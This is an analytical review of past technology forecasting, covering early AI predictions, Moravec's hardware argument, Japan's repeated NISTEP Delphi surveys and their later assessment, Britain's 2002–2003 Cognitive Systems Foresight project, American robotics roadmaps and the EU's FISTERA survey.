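Some leading AI researchers were bolder than Kahn and Wiener. In a separate review of early AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many well-known quotations to their original sources and placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

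The British mathematician I. J. Good gave more exact dates. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development of science in 1978. In 1970 he gave a later date, 1994, give or take ten years, for an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity.

Other famous quotations are less reliable. In Life magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. His denial is believable, because the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

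Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thought this sounded less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some work, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, since it may still make sense to use the machines where their lead is greatest. Simon's moderate expectations about employment therefore don't make his claim about capability any less extreme, and that claim was wrong.

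Many of their contemporaries disagreed. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy, who had helped found the field, tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that AI would advance quickly. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a RAND paper. Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus's criticisms were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

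It is hard to know how typical the optimists were. Most early AI publications contained no dated forecasts, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. A later collection of 65 published forecasts included only five by the earliest AI scientists. The first known survey dates from 1972, when 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Within 20 years was the answer of 27%, while 32% said between 20 and 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The largest group was probably right, since even 2022, the second group's latest date, now looks somewhat early. However, the survey followed some well-known disappointments, including a 1966 report that led the American government to stop funding machine translation, so opinion in 1960 may have been more hopeful.

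### Why the hardware trend gave no date

In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was almost certain that much smaller components would be available within a decade. But in 1963 he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, then a common estimate of the number of neurons in the brain, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He thought that language translation and pattern recognition might need a different kind of computer, in which many components worked together to perform each function. Today's neural networks fit this description quite well, although Shannon expected no spectacular results from simulating neurons within a decade or two.

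Minsky suggested at the 1961 discussion that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory and the right program, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704, but nobody could write such a program for it.

Chess was different because programmers knew how to turn speed into better play. A faster machine could look more moves ahead, and its playing strength rose predictably. Kurzweil used the speed of special-purpose chess computers to predict that one would win the world championship in 1998, and he was off by a year. Simon's earlier prediction had been about thirty years too early. Forecasters knew of no similar relationship to extrapolate for general intelligence.

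The best argument for using hardware trends to predict when machine intelligence would arrive came much later. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get access to faster computers. He compared the retina's work with that of computer vision programs, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that matching it would take about a hundred trillion instructions a second. From past trends, he expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s. Good consumer graphics chips now come close, and the same decade brought AI models that can converse, write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems.

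This success counts against dismissing hardware trends altogether. But developers train those models in large data centres, not on cheap machines, and Moravec's date depended on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, an error of a factor of 1,000 in that estimate moves the date by ten doublings, or fifteen years. Using the hardware also requires suitable methods, and nobody can predict from hardware trends when researchers will discover them. Kahn and Wiener extended the trend correctly to 2000, but they knew neither how much computing power intelligence required nor how to program it, so the trend was compatible with intelligent machines arriving in 1980 or in 2080.

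## Japan's national technology surveys since 1971

Japan's government has used Delphi questionnaires to survey large numbers of experts about every five years since 1971, each time asking about roughly the next thirty years. Repeating the survey makes it possible to see how similar panels change their dates over time, which most long-range forecasts don't allow because they are made only once. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute founded in 1988, has run the surveys since the fifth and published the final report of the twelfth in March 2026. Expert panels have also checked what became of the topics in the older surveys.

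### How the surveys work

Panels of specialists write the topics. Each is a single sentence, usually ending with a stage of progress: researchers will have explained something, developed it, put it to practical use or brought it into widespread use. One topic from 1992 was that better verification methods would let programmers write large software quickly and without errors. Respondents expected this by 2009, but assessors judged that year that it had not happened.

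The first survey had 644 topics and 2,482 respondents. In the twelfth, more than 4,700 experts answered questions on topics they chose from a list of 836. NISTEP's *Overview of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (2024) sets out the questions. Respondents rate their own expertise, the topic's importance for Japan and Japan's standing among advanced countries. They then choose the five-year period in which they expect the topic to be technically achieved anywhere in the world, and the one in which they expect it to be in use in Japanese society. They can instead answer "already realised", "will not be realised" or "don't know". For each forecast, they can also name up to three things Japan should deal with first, such as research funding, training, regulation or public acceptance.

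The early surveys consisted only of this kind of questionnaire. Cuhls (2016) dates the broadening of methods to the seventh survey, published in 2001, and notes that a reorganisation of science policy that year made possible a closer link with the government's main science council. Around the same time, according to NISTEP, the surveys changed their starting point from technology and the society it would produce to a desired society and the technology it would need. The panels for the ninth survey (2010) mixed disciplines and were identified by number instead of by field. The twelfth survey combines a scan for early signs of change, a study of the futures that young people and other citizens want, the Delphi survey, and a set of scenarios.

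NISTEP's *About the Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2019) states that the eleventh survey assumed no world war, catastrophic disaster or major international upheaval. The COVID-19 pandemic began within months of the second round, and the institute ran a follow-up survey in 2021. The Japanese science news site Keguan Japan reports in *Coexistence across boundaries: a forecast of society in 2050* (2026) that the importance rating of one topic, a very light sensor for detecting infections, rose from 1.00 to 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2. In the twelfth survey, the top five topics concerned battery recycling, floods, river embankments, cyber-attacks and weather prediction. Importance ratings seem to follow current worries closely, so they are a poor guide to what will matter in thirty years.

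### What became of the old topics

The Institute for Future Engineering compared how the topics of the first five surveys had fared about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey (published) | Topics | Assessed | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 2nd (1977) | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 3rd (1982) | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
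| 4th (1987) | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 5th (1992) | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

In each survey, between 64% and 84% of topics were at least partly realised, with no clear trend, but the share fully realised fell each time. The institute attributes this fall to a change in the mix of topics. Topics that respondents expected to be realised fairly soon made up 24% of the first survey, 32% of the second, 27% of the third, 13% of the fourth and less than 2% of the fifth. Topics about widespread use grew from 19% to 27% between the first survey and the fifth. Assessors find these hard to judge because they depend on social conditions, and often settle for "partly".

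A rough calculation shows how much the loss of short-term topics could matter. If half of the short-term topics and 9% of the others in every survey had come about in full within twenty years, the second to fifth surveys would have scored 22%, 20%, 14% and 10%, all within two percentage points of the real figures. Two rates can easily be found to fit four results, so this doesn't prove the explanation, but it shows that later respondents need not have been worse forecasters. The same rates don't fit the first survey, which would have scored 19% instead of 28%. Its assessors in 1989 may have been more generous than later ones, or its topics may have been easier in some other way.

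A check made twenty years after a thirty-year survey also includes topics whose forecast dates have not yet passed. In the 1992 survey, 46 life-science topics, nearly half of the topics in that field, had forecast dates after 2010. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that 29 of them had come about at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics had come about early.

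Some partly realised topics become fully realised over time. But Yokoo found that about 30% of topics stay unrealised no matter how much time passes, because they are too difficult to achieve within decades or because nobody needs them any more. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, and its share grew from survey to survey. Social obstacles and lack of demand were more common in the first two surveys, which contained more topics about society.

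### What "partly realised" can mean

In 2022 the Institute for Future Engineering reassessed the surveys of the 1990s and distinguished three kinds of partial realisation. Some topics listed several developments, only some of which had happened. Others were so vaguely defined that the assessors could say only that something like them had happened to some degree. In the third kind, a single development had been partly achieved. These are very different successes for a forecaster, but the usual headline figure counts them all together with the topics that were fully realised.

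Yokoo's list of forecasts that came true more than five years early shows the problem. It contains thirteen topics from the 1992 survey, all of which assessors had rated as only partly realised. One was space tourism in Earth orbit, forecast for 2016. Seven paying passengers had visited the International Space Station by the end of 2009, so this was close to a full success. Another, also forecast for 2016, was that humanity would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, partly by using natural energy and producing less waste heat. Greenhouse gases were still accumulating in the atmosphere in 2009, and it is hard to see how this counts as an early success unless beginning to use the relevant technologies is enough.

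The 2022 reassessment covered 1,596 topics: 1,065 from the seventh survey, 384 that had appeared only in the sixth, and 147 from the fifth that earlier assessors had rated unrealised. About 70% had come about in full or in part. Including the 147 previously unrealised topics makes this figure harder to compare with the earlier ones. The rate for the other 1,449 would be about 67% if all 147 had come about by 2022, and about 77% if none had. Both rates are similar to those for the older surveys. But because the figure combines full and partial realisation, it doesn't show whether the share of fully realised topics kept falling.

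### Computing and communication topics

When assessors counted partial realisation, health and environmental topics had high realisation rates, while transport and energy topics had low ones. NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) reports that information and communication topics had a fairly high rate of full realisation but an unremarkable rate once partial realisation was included. This suggests that these topics were partly realised less often than topics in other fields.

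One likely reason is that a computing topic often names a particular method, which a rival method can make obsolete. Yokoo found that assessors blamed alternative technologies more often in this field than in others, especially in communication. Respondents to the 1992 survey, for example, expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, to cover almost every country by 2004. Worldwide digital communication came through the internet instead.

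Respondents to the 1987 survey expected electronic newspapers to be in widespread use by 2001, delivered by satellite or terrestrial broadcasting and scrambled so that only subscribers could read them. Assessors rated this unrealised because of low demand, but by 2009 millions of people were reading newspapers on the web. The respondents had correctly expected news to become electronic, but because they were wrong about how it would reach readers, a strict grader has to mark the whole topic as a failure. The unrealised category can therefore also include forecasts that were partly right, though assessors could hardly give credit for these without accepting almost any vague resemblance.

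The surveys were more accurate about what people would do over networks. Respondents to the first survey expected a worldwide system for booking transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to foreign databanks by 1987. Those in the fourth expected a nationwide system for trading second-hand goods by 1994, which was somewhat early, as online auctions only became popular in Japan around 2000. Those in the fifth expected ordinary people in distant places to share a virtual space by 2005. That forecast was good, as Second Life, an online world open to the public, started in 2003. Yokoo counts such network services among the developments that came about, and notes that the surveys described many of them without using the word "internet".

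### What the second round does

Yokoo and Koshiba's study of the tenth survey, published in 2015, shows how feedback changed experts' answers. Experts left 96% of their importance ratings unchanged but revised dates more often. For the date of technical realisation, 85% of answers stayed the same, 11% moved towards the most common answer and nearly 5% moved away. People who had given early dates tended to choose later ones, while those who had given very late dates often chose dates at least five years earlier.

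Respondents also expressed less doubt in the second round. About a tenth of those who had first answered that a topic would never be realised, or that they did not know, now said it would be.

The number of respondents fell from 4,309 in the first round to 1,933 in the second, whereas in earlier surveys more than 80% had returned. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the first-round answers of people who stayed with those of people who left. The two groups' answers differed more than the overall results of the two rounds did. A shift in a median date between rounds may therefore reflect dropouts as well as changes of opinion.

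The figure of several thousand experts also overstates the support for any one date, because most people answered only a few topics. The average topic had 64 answers in the first round and 29 in the second. The share of respondents who thought a topic technically feasible changed by at least ten percentage points for 55% of topics with fewer than ten second-round answers, but for only 3% of those with fifty or more. Much of the change on rarely answered topics is probably noise.

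For the tenth survey, NISTEP decided to base its main analysis on the first round to preserve the range of opinion. It had reasons to worry about losing minority views. A few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents to a survey had hinted that such materials might come early, but this did not show in the combined result. Respondents to the sixth survey, conducted just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015.

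These cases show that the median forecast can miss a breakthrough, but not that minority forecasts are usually right. Respondents who predicted early breakthroughs that never came tend to be forgotten. NISTEP would have to grade all the unusual answers, including the wrong ones, to find out whether such answers deserve more weight.

### Whether expertise helped

The respondents are less specialised than the word "expert" suggests. In the tenth survey, on average 10% to 20% rated their expertise on a topic as high, about 30% as medium and around 60% as low. The instructions for the twelfth survey give currently doing research or other work related to the topic as an example of high expertise, and having read specialist literature about it or heard experts talk as an example of low expertise.

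Such self-ratings could show whether specialists forecast better than others, but only if the forecast years were compared with the actual ones. Yokoo did not make that comparison, because it was often difficult to say exactly when a topic had been realised. The realisation rates therefore can't show whether respondents with more expertise gave more reliable dates. Dalkey's result on self-rated competence can't show this either, because it came from factual questions rather than forecasts.

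There is weak evidence that specialists can be too cautious. Developments in the life sciences often happened, at least in part, earlier than expected, and Yokoo suspected a stereotyped belief that progress in this field must take a long time. The early arrivals might instead be the result of vague topics and generous grading, as with the heat budget. Respondents' age may also matter. Only 8% of those in the ninth survey were in their thirties or younger, and NISTEP held separate discussions with younger people to compensate.

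### How AI topics changed

*Changes in technology forecasts on generative AI and artificial intelligence* (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025) counts the topics in the surveys' database that mention AI. There were 13 in the fourth survey and 14 in the fifth. The number fell over the next four surveys to 10, 5, 1 and, in 2010, 0, then rose to 6, 29 and 44 in the three after that. The two peaks match periods of enthusiasm for AI that began around 1980 and 2010, allowing for the few years between writing a topic and publishing the results.

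The word search found no topics in the 2010 survey, two years before neural networks transformed image recognition. The survey did include some of what is now called AI, such as robots that could find disaster survivors, but a word search misses topics that describe a capability without using the label. Still, the panels seem to have followed the interests of researchers at the time instead of anticipating the next change.

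A few topics show how difficult it can be to learn from the repeated surveys:

- **Programming by voice.** The 1977 survey expected this to be practical by 1996. Assessors later rated it unrealised because there was little need for it. In 2026 people can describe a program aloud to an AI model and get working code, so a new assessment might come out differently, about thirty years after the forecast date.
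- **AI that imitates the brain's thought process.** This appeared in 1987 and again in 1992, when respondents expected it in 2017. Assessors rated it partly realised by the end of 2009, before any machine could hold a general conversation. The verdict depends almost entirely on how closely a program has to resemble a brain.
- **A direct interface between brain and computer.** In 1992 respondents expected this in 2020, and it too was partly realised by 2009. RAND's science panel had given the same year for its much more demanding version.
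- **Computer control of city traffic.** Successive surveys from 1971 to 1992 gave dates of 1983, 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2003. The goal was always between 11 and 19 years away. By 2010 the panels had replaced it with smaller topics, including automated driving on expressways.

The surveys repeatedly included assistance with office work, under different names. The 1987 and 1992 surveys listed a workstation that acts as a secretary, with importance scores of 61 and 53 out of 100. The 2019 survey listed a system to replace secretarial work, which scored 73, and the latest lists several kinds of personal AI. An AI chip that understands emotions appeared in three surveys from 1997 to 2005 and was then dropped. Its score fell from 64 to 49 over that period. When a panel rewrites or drops a topic, a later reader cannot easily tell whether expectations changed or only the wording.

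### AI in the latest surveys

In the twelfth survey, AI appears in topics about medicine, farming, building, disaster monitoring and government. Respondents scored topics by their importance for Japan and gave some of the highest scores to practical uses, such as supporting policy-making and preventing the spread of false information (both 85). A general-purpose AI that outperforms specialists scored 79, and measures to deal with a "singularity", the arrival of AI that surpasses humans, scored 78. These scores don't show how likely respondents thought either development was.

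Wording may affect the scores a great deal. The 2019 survey included a topic describing a society in which AI has spread so far that 30% of the working generation do not work, which scored 62. A topic in the latest survey described AI creating new jobs and halving working hours, and it scored 86. Both involve machines reducing the need for human labour, but the second sounds far more attractive.

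*The scenario survey of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (Okamura, Ogura and Kuroki, 2025) gives a date of 2038 for the second topic, which combines a halving of working hours with new jobs and more varied ways of working. Average working hours in Japan fell by only about a fifth in the three decades after 1990, so halving them by 2038 would be an abrupt change. If the new jobs and ways of working appear but hours hardly fall, a future assessor could reasonably call the topic partly realised, even though the most striking part of the forecast had failed. The survey's date for a new kind of social security, such as a universal basic income, is 2041.

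The survey team used such topics as material for twelve scenarios. In workshops, 46 researchers, practitioners and officials described a collapse, continued growth and a transformation for each of four themes. One of the main turning points was whether people could live alongside AI and robots without losing their creativity and autonomy. In one collapse scenario, dependence on AI destroys creativity. In the transformed society, robots do 70% of the work and people deliberately keep the other 30%. The scenarios started from the kind of future citizens wanted, so the transformation is better understood as a goal than a forecast.

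NISTEP also uses AI to prepare the surveys. When choosing topics for the eleventh survey, NISTEP gave its panels the ten most closely related topics from the previous survey for each subfield. It also gave them newly active research areas and press releases that software had collected from universities and other research institutions. *Extraction of close-up science and technology areas using AI-related technologies* (Gamo, Koshiba and Omoe, 2019) describes how AI was also used to pick out research areas that cut across disciplines. Experts also took part in the selection, which produced eight such areas.

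This lets a small staff search far more material than they could read. But such software can only find ideas that somebody has already published, and showing a panel the previous survey's topics may encourage it to repeat them. Even so, the number of AI topics rose from six to 29 in that same survey. By 2019, though, AI was already a major research field, so finding it in press releases was much easier than the test the panels had failed in 2010.

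## The British Cognitive Systems project of 2002 to 2003

Japan's surveys and the European expert surveys on information technologies asked experts when things would happen. In 2002 the British government's Foresight programme instead brought brain scientists and computer scientists together, in its Cognitive Systems project, to find out whether each group could use what the other knew. Foresight's *Cognitive systems* (2003) defines a cognitive system as a natural or artificial system that processes information, for instance to perceive, learn, reason or communicate. The term covers both a rat's brain and a program that recognises speech. Foresight wanted a vision of both fields for the next 10 to 20 years. That period ended in 2023, so readers can now check the project's expectations, although few had dates and none had probabilities.

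### How the project worked

The Cognitive Systems project was the first after a 2001 review of the Foresight programme, and its organisers were free to design their own process. John Taylor, the head of Britain's research councils, directed it. Seven workshops and two conferences involved 352 experts and other interested people. In its own review a year later, Foresight (2004) put the cost at £355,000, against a budget of £250,000.

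Leading researchers wrote 11 reviews of current science on subjects chosen at early workshops. Foresight's official overview, *Where brains meet technology*, lists seven reviews from the life sciences and four from the physical sciences. Some pairs covered the same problem from both fields, such as the reviews of human speech and automatic speech recognition. Morris, Tarassenko and Kenward later published the reviews as a book, *Cognitive Systems* (2005).

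Mixed groups also wrote four "grand challenges", research proposals too ambitious for one team on one grant. They covered the memories people store over a lifetime, how animals and machines work out where they are, the role of rhythmic activity in the brain, and brain-based approaches to speech and language. Conference participants supported three and rejected one.

This procedure is a reasonable test of whether researchers want to work together. It is a weaker test of whether the work will succeed, because people who give time to a project about collaboration probably favour collaboration already. Foresight counted "infectious enthusiasm" among the project's key achievements.

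### Computing power and the brain

Most of the project's expectations about technology come from Bill Sharpe of the Appliance Studio, a Bristol company. He wrote a report on applications, *Foresight Cognitive Systems Project Applications and Impact*, to stimulate debate at the conference in September 2003. Sharpe (2003) warned that he had put the report together "quite quickly", with little chance to consult specialists, and that it gave only his own view.

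Sharpe relied heavily on material from the web, including publicity. For example, he quoted a claim from Imperial College London that neurofeedback, in which people watch their own brain activity and learn to alter it, had improved musicians' performances by "an average of up to 17 per cent". He thought neurofeedback was ready to become a mass consumer technology. Shops now sell headsets for it, but most people have never used one.

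Sharpe compared brains with computers using a 1989 calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle. If a brain has 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each performs ten operations a second, the brain performs 10^16 operations a second. Sharpe expected a £1,000 PC to match this in 2030 if Moore's law continued. Moravec's estimate was a hundred times lower, which is enough to explain his earlier date.

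Whether Sharpe's PC arrives on time depends on what counts as an operation. The best consumer graphics card of 2025, which alone costs well over £1,000, does about 10^14 ordinary calculations a second. Five more years of doubling every eighteen months would multiply this by ten, to a tenth of the target. But the same card can do more than 10^15 of the very low-precision calculations that are enough to run neural networks, and multiplying that by ten would reach the target.

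Sharpe shared Shannon's doubt that computing power alone would be enough, since networks of computers in 2003 already had a combined capacity of far more than 10^16 operations a second. He saw no straightforward way to predict higher abilities from computing power. Around 2020, researchers found a partial way to do so for language models. They measured the models, without estimating what a brain can do, and showed that errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data.

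### Language before household robots

Sharpe listed some things that were hard for people and easy for computers, such as calculation, chess and logistics. He then listed "easy things" that were hard for computers: understanding a scene, understanding language, speech, picking things up and putting them together, and planning a path across a room.

This was a fair description of 2003, but machines have since made uneven progress on the second list. AI models of 2025 and 2026 can describe photographs, hold a spoken conversation and answer questions about a long document. Cheap robot vacuum cleaners can map a flat and find their way around it. Handling unfamiliar objects is still much harder. When the company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid household robot in October 2025, it planned for remote human operators to guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

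Sharpe did not foresee that language would come first. He expected robotics to become a mainstream branch of computing in the coming decades and gave it a chapter, but gave language none. He did anticipate some of the reasons for what happened. He thought machines might overtake people at some natural abilities by working differently, as IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov without playing chess like him. He also pointed out that one machine can copy what another has learned, and that driving software could practise for millions of hours. He never applied these ideas to language, which machines could learn from the enormous amount of text already in digital form.

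The official overview was less accurate. Foresight wrote that the family dog understood words better than a computer did, and that researchers would not get from speech recognition to natural dialogue "simply by throwing computer power at the problem". It advised engineers to draw on the growing understanding of how people perceive, learn and remember. It mentioned the growth of data only as something brain researchers would need help with.

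In November 2022, nineteen years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and natural dialogue with a machine soon became common. The model behind it needed enormous computing power, huge quantities of text and a network design, the transformer, that Google researchers had introduced in 2017 for tasks such as translation. Foresight was literally right that power alone would not be enough. Its advice looks worse, because the transformer did not come from new discoveries about the brain.

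The advice does have some support, though. Neural networks descend from a 1943 mathematical model of nerve cells. Demis Hassabis earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience in London before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. One of DeepMind's first successes, a program that learned to play Atari games, replayed stored experiences in a way its designers compared to a process in the brain. The project's organisers hoped for this kind of exchange, although there is no sign that they caused it.

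Learning from data was already a visible alternative in 2003. Speech recognisers learned from recordings, and that year Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues in Montreal published a neural network that learned to predict the next word of a text. Developers later trained the models behind ChatGPT on essentially the same task. Few people saw its importance at the time, so it would be harsh to blame Sharpe, who was working alone and in a hurry. It is more striking that an overview of 11 specialist reviews, several of them on speech or learning, did not mention the possibility.

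### Sharpe's applications by 2026

Sharpe did best on connected devices. He expected that within two decades anything, even a coffee cup, would go online if somebody could find a reason to connect it. The company Ember has sold mugs that connect to a phone since the 2010s. Televisions, doorbells and heating controls now routinely connect to the internet. He also foresaw that people would depend on the network for everyday things. When part of Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, some owners of internet-connected beds could not adjust them. However, Sharpe had deliberately chosen kinds of system that he thought would indisputably become mainstream, so anyone who assumed that present trends would continue might have done nearly as well.

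He wrongly expected the multi-function phone to give way to computing carried in separate items such as jewellery, glasses and coins. He thought that makers bundled many functions into one handset only because of the cost of the technology, and called this a "passing phase". Instead, smartphones took on the functions of the camera, the map and the wallet, and most smart watches still work alongside a phone.

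Sharpe expected software agents, programs that act with some independence, to trade with each other using new standards for a machine-readable web. Computers took over much trading, and since about 2010 advertisers' software has bid for space on web pages as they load. Agents that run errands for ordinary people took longer. In January 2025 OpenAI released one that could order groceries or book a restaurant table by operating a web browser. It read pages written for people, so it depended on the language ability that Sharpe had not foreseen.

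Sharpe imagined a motorway in twenty years' time on which cars approaching an accident would warn each other and brake together. Volkswagen has sold cars that exchange hazard warnings since about 2020, but the cars do not coordinate their braking, and most self-driving cars rely on their own sensors. By late 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in five American cities and had just begun to offer the public rides on freeways. Sharpe was right about how engineers would train such systems, but his date was too early.

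He expected tutoring programs that would use detailed models of how people learn to diagnose what a pupil had misunderstood. By 2025 many students were getting explanations and corrections from general AI models trained mainly on text. For artificial companions, he looked to robot pets such as Sony's Aibo and Matsushita's Tama, a talking robot cat designed for elderly people. Millions of people did come to use artificial companions, but mostly as chat programs on phones. In both cases he foresaw the use but expected the wrong technology, much like the Japanese panels that expected electronic newspapers to arrive by broadcast.

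### The social questions

Sharpe wrote his report to start a debate, so a fair assessment covers his questions as well as his expectations. He asked who would be responsible when harm resulted from many programs interacting, and what a driving test would mean in a car more competent than the learner. He noticed that cars braking together might save most people by making things worse for one driver, a dilemma that philosophers and engineers debated at length in the 2010s. A short UK government brief based on his report raised the question of how to regulate software that books holidays, bids in auctions or steers cars.

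He also predicted "unwelcome surprises" from large numbers of interacting agents, and thought the early problems of automated share trading showed what to expect. In May 2010 American share prices fell steeply and recovered within about half an hour, partly because of automated trading.

On companions, he worried that companies might manipulate people's emotional responses for profit, and that there would be virtual agents that parents would not want their children playing with. In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to artificial characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them, after families of teenagers had sued the company. He also argued that schools would need new forms of assessment once people did most mental work with machines. Schools and universities have struggled with this since 2022.

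Asking questions is easier than making forecasts, and Sharpe asked dozens, so some were bound to look prescient. The ones about companions and shared responsibility deserve more credit because they were fairly precise and came well before the products. His largest omission was whether machines would take people's jobs. RAND's automation panel had considered unemployment a very serious problem in 1964.

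### Two bolder American documents

Sharpe called his survey conservative and pointed readers to more ambitious work, such as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. It came out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce sponsored in December 2001. Its contributors considered nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science together. Sharpe noted that this combination led to much more ambitious predictions, including technology embedded in people.

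The contributors thought that fast direct links between brains and machines could transform factory work and driving within 10 to 20 years. By 2021 only a small number of patients and research volunteers had such implants. This doesn't strictly refute the contributors, since they wrote about what could happen, but it leaves little reason to trust their timing. Nordmann (2004) reported on the subject for a European expert group in *Converging Technologies* and later criticised such speculative visions.

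The other document was a 1998 roadmap for robotics from the US Department of Energy, which makes nuclear weapons and cleans up the waste. Members of Congress had asked several agencies to work on robotics, partly to improve American competitiveness. *Trends in robotics*, a summary from the same year, describes a path for research up to 2020. According to *Robotics and Intelligent Machines* (De Gregory, Lujan and colleagues, 2001), a team from nine of the department's offices drew up the roadmap with help from its laboratories. The team derived 24 objectives from each office's needs, then listed the technologies required in stages ending in 2004, 2012 and 2020. To avoid getting stuck on details, its members agreed that "80% was good enough".

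One objective for cleaning up nuclear sites was to cut workers' exposure to hazards by 50% in the first stage, 90% in the second and 99% in the third. People would first operate the machines remotely, then supervise them, and finally let them work autonomously. The team expected computing speed to double every 18 to 24 months and so to rise more than a thousandfold by 2020.

The exposure targets are precise but are a poor measure of progress in robotics, because exposure also falls when a site closes. The move to autonomy is a better test. In late 2024, engineers at the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan retrieved their first sample of melted fuel, which weighed less than a gram. They used a remotely operated device, the kind of technology the roadmap had assigned to its first stage.

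Sharpe quoted the roadmap's wider vision for 2020 as a good benchmark for ambitions in the field. In that vision, tiny robots would crawl, fly and swim together on surveillance missions, factories would fully automate even small production batches, and robots would be as indispensable to the economy as the personal computer was in 1998. By 2020 small drones were common and the world's factories used about three million robots, but few households or offices depended on a robot as they did on a PC. Slow hardware progress does not explain the shortfall, because computing speed had risen as much as the team expected.

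Pat Eicker, who led the laboratory scientists, said in Sandia Lab News' *Roadmap envisions future of robotics, defines steps to get there* (1999), "If our plan is followed, we expect a robotics revolution by the year 2020." The plan needed about $80 million a year, twice what the department was spending on robotics. By 2001, De Gregory and colleagues reported that middle managers feared having to find the money in already limited budgets. Some offices had shown little interest, and the clean-up office's focus on immediate needs had left almost no room for early robotics research.

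Eicker's forecast was therefore conditional, so the absence of a revolution does not strictly refute it. But a reader deciding whether to rely on the roadmap also needed to know how likely the department was to follow it. Sharpe called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy because the chip industry committed to the goal and gathered the resources to meet it. Chip makers' profits depended on keeping up, whereas the department's offices had many other uses for their money.

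### What changed in research funding

Foresight said in 2003 that the project had not set out to influence funding decisions, but it hoped funding agencies would take notice, and some did. The Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, offered money for research on cognitive systems if others would match it. Four research councils then joined the trust in inviting proposals that crossed the two fields, and by December 2004 they had received 15. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council also funded a network on "memories for life", the subject of one of the grand challenges.

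More than 150 scientists took part in five workshops, with no promise of funding, to see whether they could draft good joint proposals. Foresight gave the research councils a list of 60 referees who understood both fields, because interdisciplinary proposals can suffer when specialists in only one field judge them.

These results come from Foresight's review of its own project, and most of them describe activity rather than outcomes. Foresight did not report how many of the 15 proposals won money, and it was too early to know whether any of the research would succeed. Independent research that Foresight commissioned on the project's effects identified three new networks, but only 30 of the 110 people approached had responded. No one can tell how much of the cognitive systems research the councils would have funded without the project. Foresight admitted that it had been a mistake to have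 no plan or budget for work after the project ended, and it included both in later projects.

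## European expert surveys on information technologies

In the same years as the British project, the European Commission paid for a larger exercise, FISTERA (Foresight on Information Society Technologies in the European Research Area), to help it decide which research on information technology to support. FISTERA was a network of research institutes that ran from September 2002 to November 2005. It began just after the internet bubble had burst, when some people doubted that information technology would matter as much as investors had hoped.

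### Asking about goals instead of dates

In March 2000, EU leaders agreed in Lisbon that Europe should have the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010. FISTERA took six goals from this programme: jobs, wealth, competitiveness, social cohesion, social inclusion and environmental quality. Its online Delphi asked which of twelve uses of information technology, including education, health, transport and security, would contribute most to each goal. *Foresight on Information Society Technologies in the European Research Area* (Compañó, Pascu and colleagues, 2006) reports that 515 people took part, 413 of them from EU countries. *Information Society Technologies and Europe's Objectives* (Miles and Popper, 2008) adds that the survey covered research needs and Europe's ability to excel.

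Forecast dates would have been of little help to the Commission in deciding where to spend its money. A technology might arrive on time without European funding, or arrive and create no jobs. FISTERA's researchers also thought the field was moving too fast to predict which competing products would succeed or how quickly people would adopt them. Compano, Pascu and Weber (2006), who edited a book of the findings, hoped the findings would help set priorities that could "serve to justify public policy action".

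Education and learning came first for all six goals. Its overall weighted score was 1,489, far ahead of government (623), health (593), work organisation (590) and management (492). As priorities for European research, participants most often chose making systems easier to use and protecting transactions and personal information. For EU action, they ranked encouraging social and institutional innovation and reducing inequalities in access above improving networks. Policymakers, however, ranked developing new applications first.

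These rankings depended heavily on the questions. National foresight studies published after the attacks of September 2001 made security technology a high priority, but FISTERA's participants ranked it much lower. Compañó and colleagues suggested that some technology experts had overestimated its role, but the rankings don't show this, because security was not one of the six goals. Participants said only that security technology would do less than education, for example, to create jobs or include the poor, and someone very worried about terrorism could easily agree with that.

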